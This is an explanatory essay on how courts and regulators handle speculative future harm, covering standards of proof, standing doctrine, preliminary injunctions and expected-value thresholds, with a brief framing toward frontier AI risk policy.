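# How courts and agencies weigh speculative evidence of future harm, and what AI risk policy can learn

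## What must be shown before the law acts on harm that has not happened?

Courts and government agencies mostly deal with past events, such as a broken contract or a shooting, but they also have to make decisions about harm that has not happened. A judge may have to decide whether to stop a factory that its neighbours fear will poison them, and an agency may have to decide whether to keep a drug off the market because it might kill people. Nobody can prove a future harm the way they can prove a past event, and if a decision-maker waits for certainty, the harm may happen first. Legal systems have therefore developed rules about how much evidence is enough, and these rules differ considerably between fields.

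A regulator can act on early evidence of a danger that turns out not to be real, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with the artificial sweetener cyclamate. The agency banned it in 1969 because early studies had linked it, mainly in combination with saccharin, to bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later re-examined those studies along with new data and concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Sweeteners and Cancer*. It may not be entirely harmless, since an earlier version of that page mentioned that the FDA had other concerns about it. Many countries allow cyclamate, but the United States still does not.

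The opposite happened with Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis that the FDA approved in May 1999. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems among users, but it required only precautions on the label (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). The drug left the market in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. By then a clinical trial had found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide, which is roughly what the trial's rate implies if all users faced the same risk as its patients. The researchers also searched the records of British family doctors and found that a signal was present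 within two years of the launch, though they already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even so, this was a missed danger, a failure of more than five years to act against a real harm.

### Burden, standard and risk threshold

People arguing about how much proof the law should require tend to conflate three things. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be. The *risk threshold* is how likely and how serious a harm must be before a legal rule permits or requires action.

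The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. In the early 1950s the FDA had to prove a food additive unsafe, according to *Advising or Legitimizing*, a history of the outside scientists who advised the government on cyclamate. An additive that nobody had studied therefore stayed on sale. If the manufacturer had to prove safety first, the same evidence would keep that additive off the market.

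A court can change the standard of proof without shifting the burden of proof, as the US Supreme Court did in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the distributor had to prove that an exemption for outside salesmen applied. The trial court required "clear and convincing evidence" and ruled for the employees. The Supreme Court held that the distributor had to show only that the exemption more likely than not applied, and sent the case back.

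American immigration law sets two risk thresholds for future persecution. A foreigner who claims a right not to be deported to a particular country must show that persecution there is more likely than not. An asylum applicant needs only a "well-founded fear", and the Supreme Court held in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a fear can be well founded even when the chance of persecution is below 50%.

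All three elements appear in the House of Lords' *Re H Minors* (1996), an English case about a local authority that wanted to take children into care because it feared they would be sexually abused. The authority bore the burden of proving the facts behind its fear on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, but the future abuse needed only to be a "real possibility". The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, quotes a later UK Supreme Court passage that describes this as a possibility "that cannot sensibly be ignored" given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The threshold therefore falls as the harm gets worse.

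The authority in *Re H* still lost. The trial judge had rejected its only evidence of past abuse, so no proved facts supported the prediction. Two judges dissented, but the UK Supreme Court took the same view in *In re J* (2013), holding that a prediction of harm to a child must be based on proved facts. The rule protects families from losing children on suspicion. But it puts at risk children whose abuse is, say, 40% likely to have happened, because a court must give that 40% no weight.

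Because the standard of proof is separate from the risk threshold, an agency can lawfully act against a harm that it thinks will almost certainly not happen. Suppose the agency may close a plant if it finds that the chance of a fatal explosion next year is more likely than not to exceed 1%. One engineer puts the chance at 2% and another at 0.1%, and the agency thinks the first is 51% likely to be right and the second 49%. It is therefore 51% sure that the risk exceeds 1% and may close the plant, although its overall estimate of the chance of an explosion is only about 1.07%.

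The same rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If the engineer the agency trusts slightly more puts the chance at 0.5% and the other puts it at 40%, the agency is 51% sure that the risk is below the threshold. It must then leave the plant open, even though its overall estimate of the risk is nearly 20%. A rule like this ignores how large the risk is if the less trusted expert is right, which is a defect whenever experts' estimates differ by a large factor.

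*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema 2025) discusses two-level American rules for committing people considered dangerous, which require a court to find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is "likely" to do serious harm. One reading is that the state must prove, almost to certainty, the facts that place the person in a high-risk group (age, diagnosis, past violence). Another is that the court must be 90% confident that the true risk exceeds 50%. The law professor Christopher Slobogin has called the arrangement a possible "sleight of hand", because it sounds like near-certainty that the person will offend when it concerns only confidence in the forecast. It does sound that way, but the second reading still makes the test stricter, since for one real assessment tool it raises the required predicted risk from 50% to at least 65%.

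### Four meanings of "speculative"

People who oppose a lawsuit or regulation often call the feared harm speculative. The word covers several different objections, and one may apply to a harm even if the others don't.

A harm can be called speculative because it is *improbable*. A passenger's death on a given scheduled flight is improbable, though insurers can estimate its probability well. The word can also mean that *nobody can quantify* the probability, as with a war between two particular states in the next thirty years, which might be quite likely. It can mean that the harm depends on a *long causal chain*. If five things must happen in turn, and each is 80% likely once the ones before it have happened, the whole sequence has a 33% chance; with ten such steps, the chance is 11%. And it can mean that the danger has *no track record* because the product or activity is new.

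When Vioxx launched, its harm was speculative only in this last sense, because the drug had not yet reached large numbers of patients. The harm turned out to be neither rare nor indirect. Vioxx had no record of its own yet, but regulators had some evidence from the record of new drugs as a class. Moslemzadeh and colleagues report that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that pre-approval trials missed.

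The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty depends mainly on whether such a class exists. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where one knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group, such as an entrepreneur's prospects in a new kind of business.

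Knight was less strict than the commentators who often cite his distinction as a reason to keep numbers out of unique cases. He argued that the distinction hardly affects conduct in a single decision, because people turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it anyway. He also thought that errors of judgement partly cancel out over a lifetime of decisions, so a sensible person rarely treats one case as wholly isolated. His exception was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life, because no later decisions would remain to make up for a mistake.

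### When acting does less damage than waiting

Decision theory gives a simple account of where a risk threshold ought to lie. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let D be the loss from acting when there was no danger, compared with having left things alone. Let B be the net gain from acting when the danger was real, meaning the harm averted minus the cost of the measure. Acting brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of D with probability 1 − p, so on average it does better than waiting when

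pB > (1 − p)D.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(D + B) > D. The *action threshold*, the probability of danger above which acting is expected to do less damage than waiting, is therefore

p* = D / (D + B).

If the stakes are equal, p* is 50%. If a needless measure would waste $1 million and a needed one would bring a net gain of $99 million, p* is 1%. At that probability, the expected gain (1% of $99 million) and the expected loss (99% of $1 million) are both $990,000.

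Law and medicine have long used this formula. The law professor John Kaplan applied it to trials in the 1960s. As notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state it, his rule multiplies the badness of each error by its probability and compares the results. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11, or 91%, probability of guilt. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied the same reasoning to treatment, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. Doctors often reason this way without the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy.

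Small changes in what D and B include change the threshold substantially. Kaplan counted only the two errors. If a correct conviction also has positive value, B grows and the threshold falls; one proposal that Jellema describes keeps the ten-to-one ratio and yields a threshold of 83%. Other reasonable assumptions about correct outcomes give anything from 55% to 95%. The threshold also depends on how effective the measure is. In the example above, B is $99 million because the measure averts a $100 million harm at a cost of $1 million. If the measure would prevent only half of that harm, B drops to $49 million and the threshold doubles to 2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that an analyst who discounts B for the chance that the harm never comes, and then multiplies by p, counts that chance twice.

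Disagreement about the stakes is a harder problem. Jellema cites a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under Kaplan's version of the formula, staff would need to be more than 99% certain before using restraints if they applied the patients' ratio, and about 12% certain if they applied the doctors'. More evidence about how dangerous a patient is would not settle that disagreement.

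In his worked example, Jellema first assumed that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. This gave a threshold of about 10%, which he judged far too low for a detention of up to two years, so he revised the values until the threshold was near 50%. He defends this as a legitimate back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases, and it does expose the assumptions to criticism. Working this way also means that the formula is more useful for testing a proposed threshold than for producing one.

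The formula has two further limits for public decisions. When B is enormous, p* is close to zero. If D is $1 billion and B is $10 trillion, p* is 0.01%, and for a unique event nobody can tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. The formula also assumes that no more information will arrive. If a year's research could settle the matter, a temporary measure may be better than either a permanent ban or doing nothing, because D is smaller for a mistake that the agency will soon correct. But this is true only if somebody does correct it, and the cyclamate ban has stayed in place for decades after the cancer evidence stopped supporting it.

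### The ladder of standards

Lawyers usually arrange standards of proof as a ladder. In the United States its main rungs are these.

| Standard | What it demands | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence | Any evidence in the record that could support the decision | Courts that review prison discipline, for example |
| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion | Courts that review many agency findings of fact |
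| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Judges and juries in most civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above "more likely than not", with no official figure | Civil courts in certain cases, such as commitment to a psychiatric hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Very high certainty; scholars often suggest 90% to 99% | Judges and juries in criminal cases |

A court typically uses the two lowest standards, unlike the others, to review someone else's decision, and it may uphold a finding that it would not have made itself. For example, a judge who upholds an agency's ban under the substantial-evidence standard has found only that the agency could reasonably think the product is dangerous.

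The higher standards of proof follow the logic of the action threshold fairly closely. The preponderance standard lets the parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion", a phrase the US Supreme Court repeated in *E.M.D. Sales*, and the formula gives 50% when the stakes are equal. Courts demand clear and convincing evidence when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in some rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. Examples include confining someone to a psychiatric hospital, ending a parent's rights or taking away citizenship, where a mistaken decision to act does exceptional damage to one person. The standard is highest for criminal punishment, where the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020).

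The wording of legal standards is less exact than it looks. Research reviewed by Jellema found that jurors reached essentially the same verdicts under instructions such as "very likely" and "extremely likely". When researchers asked judges how probable violence must be to justify a short psychiatric commitment, their answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

Higher standards of proof mainly protect the person the state is acting against. The law takes account of the people a missed danger would hurt primarily through the risk threshold. Lawmakers who want early action against a grave harm can therefore keep the standard of proof and lower the risk threshold, as English law does for children at risk.

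The problem is especially hard for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because some of the feared harms would be catastrophic and have never happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. Acting on a false alarm could delay medical and scientific progress by years, while missing a real danger might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

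## Who may sue over harm that may never come?

Anyone who asks a US federal court to prevent a future harm must first show *standing*, a real stake in the dispute. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as excluding people who merely object to what a government or company is doing. If the plaintiff (the person suing) lacks standing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether anyone broke the law.

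The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that is "actual or imminent", that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a favorable ruling would probably remedy it. Conservation groups had challenged a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without formal consultation about endangered species. Two members had visited project areas in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards. When asked for a date, one said she didn't know, but not next year, because Sri Lanka was in a civil war. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury.

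Justice Antonin Scalia gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that requiring harm to be imminent reduces the chance of "deciding a case in which no injury would have occurred at all". He also argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws, and that Congress would hand this duty to judges if it let every citizen sue over every violation. Better forecasting can address the concern about false alarms but not the argument about the president's role.

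### Five guesses in *Clapper*

In 2008 Congress allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing that each target was a foreign agent. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued the same day, because their work involved calls and emails with people such as relatives of Guantánamo detainees. In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five justices held that they lacked standing. Justice Samuel Alito listed what would have to happen before the law harmed them:

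1. The government would decide to target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use the new law and not one of its other surveillance powers.
3. A special surveillance court would approve its procedures.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs would be parties to the communications it intercepted.

The lower court had required only an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception, but Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs also argued that they had already spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. Alito answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

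The harm here depended on a long causal chain, but counting the links can exaggerate the doubt. Justice Stephen Breyer noted in dissent that the surveillance court had approved 1,674 of 1,676 applications in 2011, and the government had withdrawn the other two. Alito's list also describes the interception of a single communication, while the plaintiffs had many. If each call had an independent 1% chance of interception, a lawyer who made 300 calls would have a 95% chance of at least one interception. Breyer thought the government would very likely intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' communications, given its motives, technical capacity and record, which included intercepting some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client.

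This criticism doesn't affect Alito's point about other surveillance powers. Even if the government was certain to intercept the plaintiffs' communications, it might have done so under a different law, and striking down the new one would not have helped them. But the plaintiffs could hardly have shown which law the government was using, because that was secret. The burden of proof is especially hard for a plaintiff to meet when the defendant holds the evidence.

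The Court softened the test in a footnote to *Clapper*. It acknowledged that it had sometimes allowed suits based on a "substantial risk" of harm, which may lead people to take reasonable and costly precautions. It had done so for alfalfa farmers who feared contamination from genetically engineered crops. The Court added that the *Clapper* plaintiffs would have failed the "substantial risk" test too.

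A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court treated "certainly impending" harm and a "substantial risk" of harm as alternatives. An anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false statements about political candidates. A state commission, which handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year, had already found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The group planned to make similar statements. The Court held that the threat of enforcement was credible enough for the group to sue.

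The law applied directly to the group, which made standing easier to establish. Under *Lujan*, standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who complain that the government regulates someone else too little. A manufacturer can therefore usually get into court to argue that a safety rule addresses a risk that isn't real, while the people the rule would protect have a harder time getting into court to argue that it is needed.

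Plaintiffs do sometimes win the right to sue over distant harm. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Rising seas threatened land that the state owned. Much of the damage lay decades away, though, and American transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. Five justices held that the risk of catastrophic harm was real even if remote, and that the prospect of reducing it somewhat was enough to let the state sue. They gave weight to the state's coast already losing land, and to the plaintiff being a state, which they said deserved "special solicitude". Four dissenters thought the connection between American car rules and the Massachusetts shoreline was too speculative.

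### How courts treat numbers

Judges have been inconsistent about whether a statistical estimate can establish an injury. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, an environmental group (NRDC) challenged an EPA rule that allowed continued production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. NRDC's expert predicted more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The D.C. Circuit spread the ten deaths over 293 million Americans and 145 years and calculated a risk of death of 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year. It called this risk trivial and dismissed the case in March 2006.

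In August the D.C. Circuit withdrew that opinion, after the EPA's expert told it that lifetime risk was a more suitable measure. The industry's expert put the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop skin cancer because of the rule. The court held that this was enough for standing, without deciding whether judges should use numbers in this way. NRDC then lost on the substance of its claim.

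The apparent risk had grown about 21,000-fold, although both sides used the same model. Counting non-fatal cancers instead of deaths raised it by a factor of 200, and counting over a lifetime instead of a year raised it by a factor of about 100. The March opinion had also given a risk of skin cancer, 1 in 21 million "over the next 145 years". By the court's own method, that is the risk for one year, and the risk over 145 years is about 1 in 146,000. A numerical risk threshold means little unless the rule also specifies which harm to count and over what period.

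Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected statistical reasoning about an organisation's members as a basis for letting it sue. The Forest Service had exempted small timber sales from public comment. One of the groups suing, the Sierra Club, had more than 700,000 members, including thousands who used the Sequoia National Forest, so some of them would almost certainly encounter an affected plot. Scalia, writing for five justices, said that relying on such a "statistical probability" would "make a mockery" of earlier cases. An organisation had to identify at least one member whom the policy would harm. The groups had relied on a member who planned to visit several unnamed forests in a system that covers 190 million acres, which was too vague to meet that requirement.

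In his dissent in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, excerpted by the constitutional scholars Gillman, Graber and Whittington, Breyer said he would ask whether the threat of harm was "realistic". He argued that it could be, even if nobody could give "precise times, dates, and GPS coordinates". The Forest Service itself said it planned thousands more of the projects at issue.

Scalia answered that judges cannot easily check what an organisation says about its members, and that if thousands of people face harm, naming one should be easy. That is reasonable for hikers, who know which woods they visit, but not for methyl bromide, because nobody can say in advance which members will get cancer or tell afterwards which cancers the pesticide caused. *Summers* did not overrule the NRDC decision, but the D.C. Circuit had already become stricter. In a 2007 case about car tyres, it required both a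 substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase was included.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months at issue. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that those people could seek damages over the false alerts and the other 6,332 could not. The majority said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may justify an order to prevent it, but that a risk that never materialised does not by itself justify damages. About 23% of the class had suffered the feared harm within seven months, so there was evidence of how often it happened. Justice Elena Kagan asked in dissent why it was so speculative that a company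 in the business of selling credit reports would sell one.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors who opposed abortion could not sue to reverse the FDA's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug. They feared that more women would take it, that some would have complications, and that they themselves would have to treat those women against their conscience. The Court replied that federal law already lets doctors refuse, and that the other harms they predicted were too remote. It reasoned that if such harms were enough, an emergency room doctor could sue over a higher speed limit.

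### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent rulings have made standing easier to establish for some plaintiffs without lowering the risk threshold for everyone. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles. A lower court wanted proof that carmakers would behave differently without the rules, but the Supreme Court, by 7–2, accepted the commonsense inference that they would probably sell more petrol cars. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that such rulings feed a perception that moneyed interests get into court more easily than ordinary citizens.

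In the Supreme Court case *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), a congressman challenged the counting of postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day. A lower court had dismissed his suit partly because he had won his previous race with 75% of the vote, so it considered any defeat hypothetical. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that candidates need not show a substantial risk of losing to sue. He reasoned that an unlawful counting rule harms every candidate, just as extending a 100-metre race to 105 metres harms every runner. He also said that requiring forecasts of election results would turn judges into "political prognosticators".

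The Court dismissed *Clapper* partly because it was hard to predict what officials would do, but in *Bost* it stopped requiring a prediction because elections are hard to predict. Roberts could drop the requirement because he defined the injury as the unfair process itself, which was certain, rather than the defeat it might cause. Jackson objected in dissent that voters share the interest in a fair election. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Kagan, agreed with the result but would have relied on the footnote in *Clapper*, because the congressman had spent money on poll watchers to guard against a substantial risk. Roberts replied that a candidate who paid poll watchers a penny would then have standing, while one who used volunteers would not.

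Preservationists fared worse in September 2026, when they tried to stop President Trump from altering the White House for a new ballroom. In an emergency order, five Supreme Court justices held that losing the chance to look at a historic site was not a sufficient injury. Roberts and three colleagues dissented, pointing out that looking is the main way people enjoy a historic building. The law professor Michael Dorf, who describes the ruling in *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (Dorf on Law, 2026), suspects that the majority wants to narrow the older environmental cases too, though such an order is weak evidence of how far it would go.

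### Counting probability times magnitude

Some scholars would replace the emphasis on likelihood with *expected value*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Sand argues in *Standing Uncertainty* that courts should read the "substantial risk" test in *Clapper* this way. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000. Courts routinely grant standing for a certain loss of much less than that, so it seems arbitrary to deny standing for the risk because the loss is unlikely. The D.C. Circuit had already said in its March opinion that the severity of a harm might affect how judges assess its probability.

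The main difficulty, as with the action threshold, is that almost any probability is enough if the harm is large enough. A 1-in-100-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans means an expected 3.4 deaths, about as many as the cancers expected among NRDC's members. The March opinion quoted another judge's warning that, by this reasoning, anyone could sue NASA for doing too little about meteorites.

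Supporters of the current doctrine add that judges should not choose which risks the government tackles first. Agencies and legislatures can compare dangers and set budgets, while a court considers only the danger in the case before it. Better risk estimates do not answer this serious objection. It is weaker when Congress has authorized citizens to sue, as it did in the Endangered Species Act. Dorf on Law makes this point and adds that hardly any other constitutional democracy limits standing so strictly. But the Court held in *Summers* that injury is a "hard floor" that Congress cannot remove.

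### Risks that everyone shares

Federal courts can hear complaints about harm to many people. *Lujan* distinguishes mass fraud and mass accidents, where many people suffer concrete injuries, from "generally available" grievances about how the government behaves. A possible catastrophe that threatens everyone equally fits neither category well, because it would injure each person concretely, but until it happens no plaintiff faces more danger than anyone else.

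The reasoning that helped NRDC does not help here either. Suppose each of 490,000 members has a separate 1-in-200,000 chance of cancer. The expected number of cases is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 91%. Now suppose the members instead face a 1-in-200,000 chance of a single disaster that kills all of them. The expected number of victims is the same, but the chance that anyone is harmed is only 0.0005%. A court that wants to be fairly sure of a real victim would hear the cancer case and dismiss the other, even though the disaster would harm far more people if it happened. Federal appeals judges rejected a suit over a particle collider's supposed danger to the Earth partly because the plaintiff had shown no credible threat.

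Plaintiffs may also be able to sue in state court, because Article III does not bind state courts. Many state courts apply similar rules by choice, but North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that its state constitution does not require the kind of injury that federal courts do. If a defendant moves a state case to federal court and the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge must normally send it back.

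State attorneys general have a further advantage, since legislatures often authorise them to enforce the law on the public's behalf. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, while the attorney general can sue without identifying a victim. States have less of an advantage when they sue the federal government in federal court, and three justices suggested in 2023 that lower courts should stop relying on the "special solicitude" that Massachusetts received. An attorney general must also prove that the defendant broke a law, which is difficult if no law yet covers the danger.

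## When will a judge stop an activity before harm occurs?

A plaintiff with standing may still wait years for a trial, and the feared harm may happen in the meantime. The main remedy is a *preliminary injunction*, an order that stops or compels conduct until the court decides the case. Some state courts call it a temporary injunction, and Florida has requested one against OpenAI. The judge has to rule before either side has gathered all its evidence, so mistakes are more likely than after a trial.

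In federal court the plaintiff must show four things:

1. The plaintiff will probably win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff will probably suffer irreparable harm.
3. The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

*Irreparable harm* is harm that a later award of money could not put right. A death qualifies, but lost business usually does not. According to Justia's *Commercial Law Opinion Summaries*, the D.C. Circuit refused an injunction in 2025 to a company trying to enforce a noncompete agreement, because money could make up for lost customers.

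### Sonar and whales

The modern wording of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The Navy had planned 14 exercises off southern California to train crews to find quiet submarines with sonar, which can injure whales and dolphins. NRDC, the group from the methyl bromide case, argued that the Navy first had to prepare a full environmental impact statement. The trial judge let the exercises continue under six conditions, and the Navy contested two of them. One required crews to switch off the sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own rules. The other required them to cut sonar power by 75% in certain water conditions.

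The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, called this too lenient because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy. He held that the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, but gave no figure for "likely". The point did not decide the case, because the trial judge had found harm to be nearly certain and Roberts held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm.

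Both sides relied on predictions. The Navy said that 40 years of sonar training in those waters had produced no documented injury to a marine mammal. That is weak evidence about beaked whales, which dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so an injured one might go unnoticed. In its own assessment, the Navy predicted 564 physical injuries, 436 of them in a species of beaked whale that might number only 1,121 off the west coast. But those figures were deliberately cautious, because the Navy counted every predicted exposure of a beaked whale as an injury.

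The appeals court dismissed the Navy's fears about worse training as "speculative" because the Navy had never trained under the contested conditions. Roberts replied that this is almost always true when a plaintiff asks a court to change a defendant's conduct. He was right, but that is a reason to examine the defendant's forecast as closely as the plaintiff's. Roberts instead largely deferred to the Navy's officers.

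Justice Breyer, who agreed that the two conditions should be lifted, found a more specific gap in the evidence. Nobody had estimated how much harm would remain once the Navy followed the four conditions it had accepted. The judge therefore could not use the prediction of 564 injuries to work out how many injuries the other two conditions would prevent.

Roberts added that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A plaintiff challenging a technology with no track record could cite that remark to argue for more caution, though Roberts did not say how much more caution a court should use.

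### The sliding scale

In her dissent in *Winter*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that courts had long used a "sliding scale", which lets a plaintiff who is very likely to win get an order even when harm is less likely. She did not think the majority had rejected this approach, although its requirement that harm be likely leaves little room for it.

Some appeals courts still apply a more lenient test. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, a plaintiff may get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about who should win, a lesser showing than probable success, according to a LexisNexis guide for lawyers. But the balance of hardships must tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour, and irreparable harm must still be likely. *Preliminary Injunctions* (2023), a law review article, describes a split among the appeals courts and includes the Fourth Circuit among those that gave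 up a more lenient test after *Winter*.

A dispute over logging in Oregon's Elliott State Forest illustrates the Ninth Circuit's approach. Environmentalists said the logging would harm the marbled murrelet, a threatened seabird, and the two sides' experts disagreed about whether the birds used the land. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, the trial court required the environmentalists only to raise serious questions on that point. The court stopped the logging, and after a full trial it found that the birds did use the land.

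This scale helps a plaintiff whose legal claim or underlying facts are in doubt, but it helps much less when the feared harm is an improbable catastrophe, because the plaintiff must still show that the harm is likely.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024) that government agencies must meet the same test unless Congress says otherwise. Starbucks had fired several workers who were trying to unionize a Memphis café, after they let a television crew in outside opening hours. The National Labor Relations Board started proceedings, which usually take years, and asked a court to reinstate the workers in the meantime. The lower courts required little more than a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it was hard to imagine how the board could lose under such a test, and the Court sent the case back.

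Justice Jackson agreed that the four-part test applied, but wanted judges to give more weight to Congress's decision to put the board in charge of labour disputes. She noted that the workers' case was still pending more than two years after the firings. Congress can make orders easier to get, as it has for trademark owners. If an owner will probably win, the court presumes irreparable harm unless the other side rebuts that presumption.

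### A formula for injunctions

Judge Richard Posner expressed the judge's choice as a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had declared that its contract with its American distributor was over, and a trial judge had ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner upheld the order, reasoning that a judge who might be wrong either way should choose the mistake with the lower expected harm.

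Let P be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Multiplying each harm by the probability of the mistake, as in Kaplan's rule for trials, gives an expected cost of P × Hp for refusing and (1 − P) × Hd for granting. The judge should therefore grant the injunction if

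P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

which is the same as P > Hd / (Hp + Hd).

In this formula, P is the chance that the plaintiff wins the case, which differs from the probability in the similar formula for the action threshold. The chance that the harm will happen is part of Hp.

Suppose neighbours sue to close a chemical plant that they say is breaking a safety law. There is a 2% chance that it will explode before the trial ends, causing $5 billion of irreparable harm. The expected harm from leaving it open, Hp, is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. Closing the plant until the trial ends would cost its owner an unrecoverable $40 million, so the neighbours need a chance of winning above 40/140, or about 29%. If their chance is 40%, leaving the plant open has an expected cost of $40 million (40% of $100 million) and closing it has an expected cost of $24 million (60% of $40 million), so the judge should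 close it.

If the neighbours' chance of winning, P, is only 10%, refusing the injunction costs $10 million and granting it costs $36 million. The judge should therefore leave the plant open, even though the expected loss from an explosion is two and a half times the cost of closing. The formula gives this result because the plant is probably operating lawfully, and the court's task is to protect the neighbours' legal rights. If no law covers a danger, P is close to zero, and even strong evidence of the danger will rarely be enough to justify an injunction.

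The neighbours would probably lose under *Winter* even with a 90% chance of winning at trial, because a 2% chance of an explosion does not make one likely. They could argue that living beside an illegal danger is an irreparable harm, but a court might not accept that. Posner described his formula as a "distillation" of the usual four-part test, not a new legal standard. But a very large Hp can compensate for a low probability in his formula, while the four-part test sets a separate minimum for each element.

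Judge Luther Swygert predicted in dissent that lawyers would "dust off their calculators and dress their arguments in quantitative clothing". The inputs are hard to measure. An injured whale, for example, has no agreed price, and each side has a reason to inflate its own losses.

The Fourth Circuit took up a related problem in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Unions and a retirees' group had sued to keep staff of DOGE, a Trump administration body set up to modernise government technology, away from Social Security records. In a similar case, an earlier panel had suggested multiplying together the plaintiff's chances of winning each issue. A plaintiff who must win five independent issues, with a 75% chance on each, has a 24% chance overall.

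Nine of the 15 judges rejected this method. They doubted that a judge can usefully distinguish 75% from 70% or 80%, a difference that matters because at 70% the overall chance falls to 17%. They also pointed out that success on one issue can change the odds on another. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for the overall chance, but a plaintiff who must win every issue can still be likely to lose the case even when likely to win each issue. The judges accepted that complex cases can be harder to win.

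### Orders against feared nuisances

Judges also faced these questions in older cases about nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably interferes with other people's land or with public health. Lawyers call a nuisance claim *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears", when the interference has not yet begun. The plaintiff usually wants a permanent order after a full trial, so the judge has more evidence than at the preliminary stage.

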